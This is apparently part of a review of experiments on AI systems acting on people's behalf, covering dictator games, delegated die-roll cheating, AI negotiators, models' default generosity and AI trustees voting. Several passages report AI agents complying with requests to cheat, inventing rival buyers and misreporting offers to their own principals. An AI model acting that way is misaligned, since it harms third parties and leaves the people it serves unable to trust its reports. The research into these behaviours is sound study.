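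Comparing both sets of choices with everyday behaviour might help, but the experiment had no group that made the same choices without training an algorithm. The researchers note that α and β are unusual in both being positive in the two Full Pivotality treatments. That could mean that being the only trainer makes people more generous than normal, and that pooling brings them back towards their usual behaviour. Treiman and colleagues found that people played the ultimatum game differently when they knew they were training an AI, which they see as a problem for any algorithm meant to learn unbiased preferences. The effects of training an AI and of pooling the data could partly cancel out, so the selfish data from a large pool might be closer to what people ordinarily do.

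A developer could try to correct for pooling by adding the estimated difference back to each person's β. The estimate is about 0.14, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.28. The correction would also make sense only if the developer had already decided that the more generous choices were the right ones.

### The case for explicit rules

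Klockmann and colleagues see these results as another reason to give machines explicit ethical guidelines. They propose combining machine learning with conventional programming that sets rules about morality or fairness. In their view, pooling data makes training more democratic but less moral, which they call a challenging dilemma.

An obvious objection to a rule is that it replaces people's preferences. Suppose an AI must never keep money for a principal who is ahead if the other person would gain more than twice as much as she would lose. It would then have to choose 800 / 510 over 940 / 150, whatever it had learned. The rule makes it act as if every principal's β were at least one third. This would override the preference of the average dictator in No Pivotality, whose β was 0.25, but the average dictator in Full Pivotality, whose β was 0.39, would have chosen 800 / 510 anyway.

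Someone who regards the Full Pivotality choices as people's real preferences could argue that the rule reflects those preferences more accurately than pooled data does. This argument works only for the average person, because a principal who would keep the €1.40 even when she alone was responsible would still get a system that gives it away.

The rule could instead rest on what the receiver, who has no say in the training, is owed. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that where AI helps shape the basic structure of society, it must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. On this view, a system that helps decide who gets bail must do more than copy its trainers accurately. The argument is much weaker for an AI that splits a few euros between two people, where following the owner's wishes may be acceptable.

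Less intrusive remedies would change how developers collect the data. Klockmann and colleagues recommend making each person's responsibility explicit, and suggest that companies remind employees that ethics matters in every decision, even when it is one of many that train an algorithm. They didn't test such reminders. If everyone had their own stand-in, each person would be its only trainer, but if the stand-ins then voted, people might feel that their stand-in's vote hardly counted and train it more selfishly. Klockmann and colleagues also mention a proposal by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft to create "idealized" training data. As with an explicit rule, somebody would have to decide what ideal behaviour is, and the data would be harder for the public to inspect than a rule.

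Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, notes that an AI system pursues a single objective while people have different ones, so its decisions create winners and losers. He argues for democratic control over algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. But a voter in a large electorate has even less influence than a dictator in No Pivotality. Klockmann and colleagues recognise this problem and ask how democracies can involve citizens in designing these machines without weakening their moral behaviour in the same way. They cite an experiment by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted strategically to avoid casting the deciding vote for an unpopular result.

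Voting on a rule differs from the dictator game in how much a person gains by acting selfishly. A dictator in No Pivotality could still earn up to €3.60 more from a single selfish choice, however little her data affected the algorithm. A citizen's vote is so unlikely to change the result that she has an excuse to vote selfishly but gains almost nothing by doing so, so people might well vote for more generous rules than they would follow with their own money.

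## Experiments on instruction: people who tell an AI to act for them

Someone who instructs an AI can leave uncomfortable choices unstated, whereas a dictator who trains an algorithm by example has to make every choice herself. For example, a seller who tells an AI to get a good price for her car hasn't said whether it may keep quiet about a noisy gearbox.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), compare a prompt (the text a person gives a language model) to what economists call an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation that might come up. The AI still has to act in situations the prompt leaves out, and what it does then often depends on the default values from its developer's training. Many of these gaps are oversights, but a gap can also let the person benefit from a selfish or dishonest act without having asked for it.

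### Asking for profit instead of lies

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of such gaps. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls totalled 35 and ten sixes would total 60, so participants could earn up to 25 cents more by lying.

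In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program. The last column of the table shows how many people would count as honest if everyone chose at random.

| Who reported the rolls | Who counts as honest | Honest share | Share if choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
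| The participant | anyone whose reports all match the rolls | 95% | almost 0% |
| A program with a rule for each number | anyone whose rules report every number as rolled | about 75% | almost 0% |
| A program trained on one of three sets of examples | anyone who picks the set with accurate reports | about 50% | 33% |
| A program with a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | anyone who picks the accuracy end | about 15% | 14% |

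A second study of 801 people made the program optional. About half of those who had the option used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or having others see it. A participant who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 2 as a 6. With the dial, she only had to say how much she cared about profit. At the intermediate settings, the program changed rolls at random until the total reached a target, so she could earn extra money without choosing which rolls to misreport.

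The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Anyone who moved it one step away from accuracy counted as a partial cheater, and people who didn't think much about the setting would produce roughly the 15% the researchers observed. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they measured the size of the reported rolls and when they changed the labels on the dial. These checks make the labels and the strict definition of honesty less likely explanations, but they don't rule out careless choices.

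Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness also can't explain this drop. Some people may be more comfortable with a lie, even one they have spelled out, simply because a program makes the report.

### Written instructions and who carries them out

People usually instruct a chatbot in ordinary language, as precisely or as vaguely as they like. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write two instructions for the die-roll task, one for a chatbot and one for another participant who would report the rolls. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who asked for whatever seemed right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

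Afterwards, the researchers asked each writer which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. By the writers' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for chatbots and those for people. Independent raters who read the instructions judged that 40% asked for some cheating.

The raters and the writers agreed that about 15% of the instructions asked for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time. The raters saw partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, but the writers acknowledged it in only 10%. The raters may have been too suspicious, or some writers may have hinted at cheating and then not admitted it. Köbis and colleagues accept that the writers' accounts may understate dishonesty.

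Another 975 people then acted as the human agents. They earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, which gave them a reason to obey. When the writer wanted honesty, both the human agents and GPT-4 nearly always complied. Across this study and a later one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for chatbots.

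The language models did better on individual fidelity, since they more often did what the principal wanted. But people who write vague instructions may be relying on the conscience of whoever carries them out. Someone who tells her accountant to lower her tax bill can expect the accountant to refuse to do anything illegal. If she gives the same instruction to an AI system that seldom refuses, she may get a false tax return that she didn't explicitly ask for.

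Lying in the die-roll task cost only the researchers money, so it is weak evidence of how much people care about one another. The tax study is closer to a test of social preferences. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their income, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. The 695 people in the final sample wanted chatbots to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. The difference was statistically significant but small, and raters who read the instructions did not detect it.

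Köbis and colleagues also tried adding six different warnings to the models' prompts. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly complied with requests for full cheating after each of the other five warnings, but not after this one. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly refused after any of the warnings. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

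A principal can also avoid giving instructions by choosing an agent whose record suits them. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people different agents' past die-roll reports and let them pick an agent. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In an older experiment, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found the same kind of behaviour in a modified dictator game between people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) report in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that principals in that game tended to choose agents who would give away the least, and donations fell.

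Delegating a decision doesn't always make people less generous, though. As their title indicates, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found more prosocial behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a collective risk dilemma, a game in which everyone may lose if the group contributes too little. In the die-roll task, dishonest gains took nothing from other participants and did not depend on what they did, but in a collective risk dilemma, a selfish agent can leave the person it acts for worse off.

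### How others treat someone with a stand-in

Letting an AI decide can also change how other people treat the person it acts for. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people in the United Kingdom play five two-player games. In each game, an early version of ChatGPT could take over the decision for one player, who still received the money.

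In the trust game, the first player can send 2 points, which triple to 6, and the second decides how many of the 6 to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate. In the stag hunt, a player earns the most by cooperating if the other player also cooperates. In the coordination game, the players have to pick the same planet from a list of five. The ultimatum game is the one Treiman and colleagues used.

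| Participant's behaviour | When a person decided for the other player | When ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Points offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

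Many of these changes could be strategic. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is unpredictable has less reason to cooperate with it, and someone who expects it to accept low offers can make one. The points returned in the trust game are better evidence about social preferences, because the game ends there and participants have no strategic reason to return more or less. Participants returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them, even though the principal bore the loss. They may have cared less about her, or felt they owed her less because she hadn't chosen to trust them herself.

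So even a stand-in that copies its principal perfectly could leave her worse off than if she had decided herself. Jarrett and colleagues' proof that perfect copies preserve the outcome applies only if the other participants behave as they would without the stand-in. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, participants did so when they couldn't tell who had made the decision. They treated the other player much as they would treat a person, even though they knew that player might have secretly handed over to ChatGPT and expected this to happen.

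#### Personalising ChatGPT

For half the groups, the researchers tried to give ChatGPT the principal's preferences. Before learning the rules of the games, each participant answered seven either-or questions, including "selfishness or altruism" and "fairness or efficiency". The researchers had already asked ChatGPT to make the decisions as a person with each of the 128 possible combinations of answers would. They then used the decisions it had made for the principal's combination.

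Personalisation had no detectable effect on how people treated the other player or on how often they used ChatGPT. Participants thought it improved the match between ChatGPT's decisions and the other person, but their rating rose only from 1.5 to 1.9, just below the midpoint of the 0 to 4 scale. They had some reason for doubt, because an answer such as "altruism" doesn't indicate how much someone would give up, or whether they would give it to a person richer than themselves. Such answers therefore barely constrain α and β. Dvorak and colleagues note that other methods, such as learning from someone's past decisions, might work better.

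#### When people handed over the decision

Participants who had the choice let ChatGPT make 38% of their decisions when the other player would know about it and 41% when it would be secret. When its use was open, the rate ranged from 24% in the stag hunt to 51% for the decision to trust. The small increase under secrecy suggests that some people expected a bad reaction. Participants may also have delegated to avoid effort, because they had to write a justification for every decision they made themselves.

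ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who delegated to avoid blame for a selfish choice didn't get that choice. A player who defected against a cooperator would have earned 8 points and left the other player 1, but with ChatGPT deciding for her, each would get 5. About 44% of participants defected against a human opponent, so the model's choice would have been wrong for many people. In the trust game, however, ChatGPT returned little when others trusted it. Whether it was too generous or too selfish therefore depended on the game as well as on the person it acted for.

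### Bargaining through written instructions

In the car-sale experiment by Imas and colleagues, each participant wrote two prompts for an AI agent, one for buying a used Toyota Camry and one for selling it, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. The agent then negotiated with another participant's agent. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus based on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

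Although the stand-ins were built on the same model, their results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in person. The prompt writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the stand-ins had no information about the writers except the prompts. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the prompts' text, explained 63%. The 63% figure may be somewhat too high, because embeddings contain many numbers and can pick up chance patterns, but the wording clearly mattered.

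This doesn't mean that the stand-ins reflected what their principals wanted. Imas and colleagues deliberately gave everyone the same goal, so differences in the results had to come from other things, such as skill, effort or beliefs about how bargaining works. They call the ability to get an AI to pursue your goal "machine fluency". In a sale like this one, fluency largely determines how the money is divided. If a skilled seller's stand-in agrees on $21,000 instead of $20,000, the seller gains the $1,000 that the buyer loses.

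*Agentic Interactions* reports that gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they have in ordinary negotiations, so people who do well in person did not always do well through an AI agent. A group could therefore show as much variety with agents as without them while the gains went to different people, which would count against collective fidelity.

#### When instructions made little difference

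In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, the company's language model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. AI agents then traded for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals for goods worth just over $4,000 in total.

Some employees told Claude to bargain hard, while others wanted to be friendly, including one who cared about being "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions sold their goods for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

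The model made a clearer difference. In two of four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in markets where the median price was $12. People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred the results from Haiku. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also describes research that found large differences in bargaining skill between AI agents.

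Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its results and those of Imas and colleagues. One likely reason is that Claude conducted the interviews, which would make up for some of the differences in people's ability to write a prompt. Anthropic's test was also narrower, since it only compared aggressive instructions with the rest, and it wasn't very precise. The estimate for aggressive buyers is compatible with anything from paying about $3 less to about $4.50 more, so the instructions could have mattered as much as the model did.

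Still, Claude may have treated friendliness as a matter of style rather than as a social preference. It followed instructions about style well, and one employee's stand-in negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. If the employee who wanted to be nice meant for his colleagues to get better prices, there is no sign in the results that they did. Testing this properly would require measuring people's α and β before they write instructions, then checking whether the stand-ins of more generous people leave more for the other side.

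#### Gaps the principal didn't intend

Some gaps in Project Deal came from missing information rather than moral cover. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and one person bought the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The choice suited his taste, but Claude had no information about the snowboard he had.

Similar problems can affect how a stand-in searches. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulated a market for AI agents, found that every model was strongly biased towards the first offer it received. Responding quickly helped sellers 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A buyer who asks for the best option presumably wants the stand-in to compare several, but may not think to say so.

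### Are agreeable stand-ins easy to exploit?

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that chatbots make poor negotiators because developers train them to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus. Such a model, they say, may reveal its principal's private information without being asked and give way at the first sign of resistance, so the other side can predict and exploit it.

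They trained a small language model to bargain more strategically. Before training, only 3% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, so it usually had no room to compromise. After training, 78% were. The best single version averaged 0.627 across six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.1 (0.619).

These scores measure how well the stand-in served its own side. Training on them suits a principal who cares only about her own result, which in the dictator game means that her α and β are both zero. If she wants a fair deal for a colleague, a stand-in that concedes easily could match her preferences better than one that bargains hard. Revealing her highest price without permission is harder to defend, since she could have chosen to share it.

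Being agreeable may not be a weakness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for stand-ins that negotiated for them. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warmth was among the traits associated with success. This is compatible with Hua and colleagues' claim about stand-ins that concede too soon, because a negotiator can be warm in tone and still firm about the price.

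Stand-ins can also go too far in the other direction. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the stand-in worked alone from a full description of its principal's preferences, and in others it could consult its principal during the negotiation. Another language model played the principals, so the experiment tests how stand-ins respond to messages, not what real people would ask for.

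The stand-in's side earned 13.7% more on average when the stand-in had a principal to consult. The gains were largest in simple games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as dividing $100. They disappeared in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. Stand-ins with a principal to consult also misled the other side about twice as often, for instance by inventing rival buyers. Some presented a principal's mild preference as a fixed limit.

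In one version, the principal only sent neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings vanished, but the increase in misconduct remained. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and earnings overall, so the AIs weren't misbehaving just to get their principals a better deal. The misconduct harmed the other side without serving any preference the principal had expressed.

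### Preferences people would rather not own

In Köbis and colleagues' first study, 95% of people who reported die rolls themselves were honest, but only about 15% of those who instructed an AI using a dial chose the honest setting. An AI that learned from the first group's behavior would act very differently from one that followed the second group's instructions, although either could be said to do what people want.

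One interpretation is that people wanted the extra money all along, and the dial gave them an excuse to pursue it without the embarrassment of lying. Klockmann and colleagues' dictators, who became more selfish when others shared the training, could have been using a similar excuse.

Another possibility is that people do care about honesty, but object much more to telling a lie themselves than to having a program tell one for them. α and β can't describe this preference, because it depends on who acts as well as who gets what. If a stand-in lies, its principal gets the money without having personally lied, so she may be satisfied with a result she would never have brought about herself. Asking her afterwards whether she is happy with it therefore won't settle whether a faithful stand-in should have lied.

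If instructions left no gaps, the person giving them would at least have to choose. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions, and making it easy not to delegate. In both the die-roll and tax studies, 74% of the people who had tried reporting for themselves and through others said they would rather do it themselves in future. An AI could also describe a doubtful step and ask for approval before taking it. But this takes up some of the time the person hoped to save, and Chen and colleagues' model suggests that people supply only as much information as they think is worth the effort.

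Approval also requires an accurate account of what the principal is approving. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, stand-ins misbehaved towards their own principals in 14.3% of the games that allowed consultation. One stand-in told its principal that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. A principal who agrees to a deal based on a false report like this has taken responsibility for something she didn't choose.

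## Tests of the values a language model brings with it

Suppose a user asks a stand-in to divide $100 between him and a stranger and says nothing else. The stand-in has to choose an amount, and it can base it only on the language model's default values. If the user adds that he is fairly generous, the language model still has to decide how many dollars "fairly generous" means. These defaults correspond to the prior in Chen and colleagues' model, so they matter more when the stand-in knows less about the user.

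*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences settle a choice. Instead of asking the user, a system built on these models may therefore do something she never authorised and present it as what she wanted.

### Half for the stranger

In an early study, Mei and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with people in the dictator game and several other games. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that a randomly chosen model response was, on average, more typical of human responses than a randomly chosen human response. A model can pass this test fairly easily by always giving the most common human answer, because people often give uncommon ones.

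Later tests found that most models gave away more money than people do. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues asked eight models to split $10, using ten neutral wordings ten times each. Most of the models typically gave away half. People give about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-study by Engel that the researchers cite. When models did not split the money equally, they mostly gave more than half, although Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), three of four models gave significantly more than people did.

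*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons across many games and concludes that models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than people. These descriptions can conflict, since the equilibrium for selfish players in the dictator game is to give nothing. The review also notes that readers can rarely work out from the published studies how large the difference between models and people is.

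Models may be reproducing what people think is right rather than what people do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the equal split as the social norm in the dictator game, but the 28% average shows that people often give less. A model also loses nothing by being generous, because the money isn't real and wouldn't belong to it. But if a model is deciding for someone who would have given $28 out of $100, giving half costs her $22.

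The default also depends on details that shouldn't matter. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini was far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a sad framing made reasoning models give more, as it does with people, but had less consistent effects on other models.

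### Playing for yourself or advising someone else

In most of these experiments the model plays with its own money, but an AI that decides on someone's behalf handles that person's money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. Some prompts made the model a player, and others asked it to advise a player called Player A. Player A offers another person a share of a pot and keeps the whole pot if that person refuses, so Player A has no strategic reason to offer anything.

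The table gives the share of the pot each model offered, as estimated by the researchers' regressions for prompts that didn't ask for reasons.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, addressed as "you" | Playing as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
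| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half of its own money but advised Player A to keep almost everything, as if Player A's β were close to zero. A developer who tested it only as a player would expect it to be generous when acting for someone else, but it could be selfish. OLMo 2 gave away about half in every role, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the role.

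Some of the models' explanations suggest that they had confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", although a refusal would not have reduced its payoff. Gemma 3 offered almost nothing, and its explanation described this as a bet that the other player would prefer something to nothing. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but these reasons are about strategy rather than regard for the other person.

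Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, in which a trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount. In this version, offers moved towards zero, so a default measured in one setting may not carry over to another. The change isn't necessarily inconsistent, since many people who would share with a stranger wouldn't give a bank a discount.

### Estimates of α and β

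Most estimates for language models use an older formula by Fehr and Schmidt, which subtracts a penalty for inequality from a person's own payoff. If she is ahead, her utility is

own payoff − guilt · (own payoff − other's payoff)

which equals (1 − guilt) · own payoff + guilt · other's payoff. The guilt parameter is therefore the same as β in the formula that Klockmann and colleagues use. The envy parameter, which applies when she is behind, is α with the sign reversed.

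In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma played the ultimatum game, and its choices implied a β (aversion to being ahead) of about 0.54 and an α (aversion to being behind) of about −0.45. This is the opposite of the usual human pattern, in which people mind being behind more than being ahead. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found that models' choices showed more guilt and less envy than people's. For comparison, the dictators in Klockmann and colleagues' Baseline treatment had a β of about 0.40 and a slightly positive α.

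The small difference between 0.40 and 0.54 matters because 0.5, the threshold for one-for-one trades, lies between them. When dividing a fixed pot, someone who follows the formula perfectly keeps everything if her β is below 0.5 and gives half if it is above.

Cook and colleagues' estimates are much higher. Converted from logarithms, they imply a β of about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the nine models and 0.17 for the other, Llama 4 Maverick. For people, the researchers cite guilt and envy parameters both below 0.5. A β above 1 would mean that a model would throw away its own money rather than stay ahead, which is hard to believe.

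The experiment can't establish values that high. With a fixed pot, the choices depend only on how quickly offers become less likely below an equal split and how quickly they do so above it. The formula describes these two quantities with three parameters, α, β and one for randomness. Cook and colleagues' estimates for Mistral v0.3 correspond to a β of 1.81 and an α of −1.66, but a β of 0.80 and an α of zero would predict exactly the same offers if the model's choices were less random. The data do support a β above 0.5 for the models that favour equal splits.

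Splitting a fixed pot also can't show whether a model wants equal shares or cares about total welfare, because the total never changes. An updated version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports tests in which newer models chose between pairs of allocations, as in the work of Klockmann and colleagues. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to favour the larger total, and Llama 3 was more selfish. So a model that splits $10 equally might still choose 1,050 / 270 over 690 / 390, which is more equal but has a smaller total.

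### Instructions that change the default

Describing the principal to a model may not override its defaults. Cook and colleagues gave seven models descriptions of 60 invented Americans, including a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with an "occasional competitive streak". The descriptions explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. One model, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and justified the offer in an accountant's terms. The descriptions may be partly to blame, since they say little about how someone treats strangers.

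Naming the trait has a stronger effect. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had three chatbots play trust games as selfish, unselfish or neutral players. The persona affected the results more than the choice of chatbot did. But all three chatbots exaggerated the selfish persona, trusting and repaying others less than people did. A user who says she is a bit selfish could therefore get an AI system that makes much more selfish decisions than she would.

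Developers can also change a model's default behaviour by altering its internal activity. Cook and colleagues measured how this activity differed between a prompt that called the model "rationally optimizing" and one that called it "fair and equitable". Adding or subtracting the difference while the model ran moved its dictator-game offers towards zero or towards half. At extreme strengths, this made even Gemma 3 share. A user would have no way of knowing that somebody had made such a change.

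Preferences measured with standard tests may not carry over to more complicated decisions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different sets of priorities and measured their preferences with 15 standard tests. The models then played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as managing a shared resource. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

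The researchers also estimated preferences from the games themselves. A model may look selfish because it plans only one round ahead, so they estimated short-sightedness, habit and random lapses separately. Estimates from one game helped somewhat in predicting choices in the others. The estimates broadly reflected the instructed priorities, but the weights varied between models and games. Dictator-game results alone are therefore a poor guide to how an AI acting on people's behalf would manage a shared resource such as a village's water supply.

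### Less variety than people

If one language model acts for a large group, it can match the group's average and still be wrong for most members, as in Castro and colleagues' model. It therefore matters whether the language model's choices vary as much as the members' own choices would.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to imitate people in economic games and personality surveys. For six of the leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the spread of responses was only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. These figures are averages over nine tasks, so the shortfall in the dictator game alone could be larger or smaller. Some shortfall is reasonable when a model has little information about the people it imitates.

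Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave responses about as varied as people's (93% of the human spread). But it often matched those responses to the wrong people, and it ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* found exceptions among smaller open models such as Llama and Qwen, whose decisions were more varied. This variation makes a model a better stand-in only if it matches differences between the people the model decides for. If Gemini gives away more because someone typed "BTC", for example, its choices vary more but don't reflect people's preferences any better.

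Uniform defaults can also affect how a whole population treats particular people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models divided up to 30 cents with someone who had commented on a man and a woman, one of whom was a doctor. Claude gave 15 cents if the person had said the two were equally likely to be the doctor, and nothing if the person had said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents either way. People in the original study also gave less to someone who said the man was more likely, but if thousands of them let Claude decide for them, that person might get nothing from any of them.

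### A hundred invented voters

Default values also matter in politics, especially if an AI stand-in acts as a trustee, using its own judgment. Fulay and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The test used 100 invented Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

The models voted on ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each policy appeared in two opposite wordings. The researchers determined a model's default by asking it whether the policy would benefit society as a whole.

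The delegate simply predicted the voter's vote, while the trustee scored each result for the voter from 0 to 100 and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In one version, the model gave a short-term and a long-term score, which the researchers combined as

w · short-term score + (1 − w) · long-term score

where w is the weight on the short term. In the other version, it gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and the total was

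u₀ + d · u₁ + d² · u₂ + d³ · u₃ + d⁴ · u₄ + d⁵ · u₅

With d = 1, every period counts equally. With d = 0.5, the first five years make up about half of the total weight.

For example, one invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the policy 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored rejecting it 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes yes if w, the weight on the short term, is below 0.5 and no if it is above.

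The time horizon doesn't explain every change. Margaret, another Republican, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o's delegate opposed a universal pension on her behalf, but its trustee scored the pension higher in both the short term (85 to 50) and the long term (90 to 40), so it would support the pension at any value of w. The trustee's vote differed from the delegate's because it was based on Margaret's finances rather than her politics.

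### How far trustees moved towards the default

The next table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default. The trustee figures are for a heavy weighting of the long term.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, so the proposal would have passed in a referendum either way. With Claude Haiku alone, support rose from 46% to 92%, and the proposal would have gone from losing to winning by a wide margin.

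Part of the shift towards the default seems to be a tendency to favour whatever is proposed. When Claude Haiku's default was yes, agreement with it rose from 65% to 97%. When its default was no, agreement hardly changed, from 64% to 66%. GPT-4o mini's trustee voted for a universal pension for every voter, but also backed the opposite proposal, that people should earn their pensions individually, 81% of the time. For Claude Sonnet, agreement rose from 58% to 80% when the default was yes and from 57% to 68% when it was no. So there appears to be a real pull towards the default, at least in Sonnet, but the overall figures probably exaggerate it for the two smaller models.

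Agreement with the default on contested policies changed the most for Republican profiles, rising from 19% to 62%. It rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Agreement also rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, compared with a rise from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues interpret these shifts as bias, since the defaults on contested policies leaned liberal. For the poorer voters, the shifts may instead reflect the trustee's instructions to consider the voter's own benefit, because government pensions, housing and healthcare may really be in their financial interest. This explanation fits votes on abortion or immigration less well. Even on pensions, Margaret might reply that self-reliance is part of what is good for her, and that the trustee had considered only her finances.

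### Do trustees judge better?

On policies where experts agree, trustees usually voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among trustees. Across these policies, Republican profiles agreed with the experts 68% of the time as delegates and 87% as trustees. Fulay and colleagues conclude that a trustee can make better-informed decisions when experts agree, but is more biased when they don't.

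The experiment can't establish the first half of that conclusion. On every settled policy, the experts' view was also the models' default, except in one wording, where Claude Sonnet's default opposed allowing genetically modified food "because they are safe to consume", although it also opposed a ban. A trustee would have voted the same way whether it weighed the evidence well or fell back on its default. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need policies on which a model's default is wrong. They could also train a model to have a different default and check whether its trustee votes change too.

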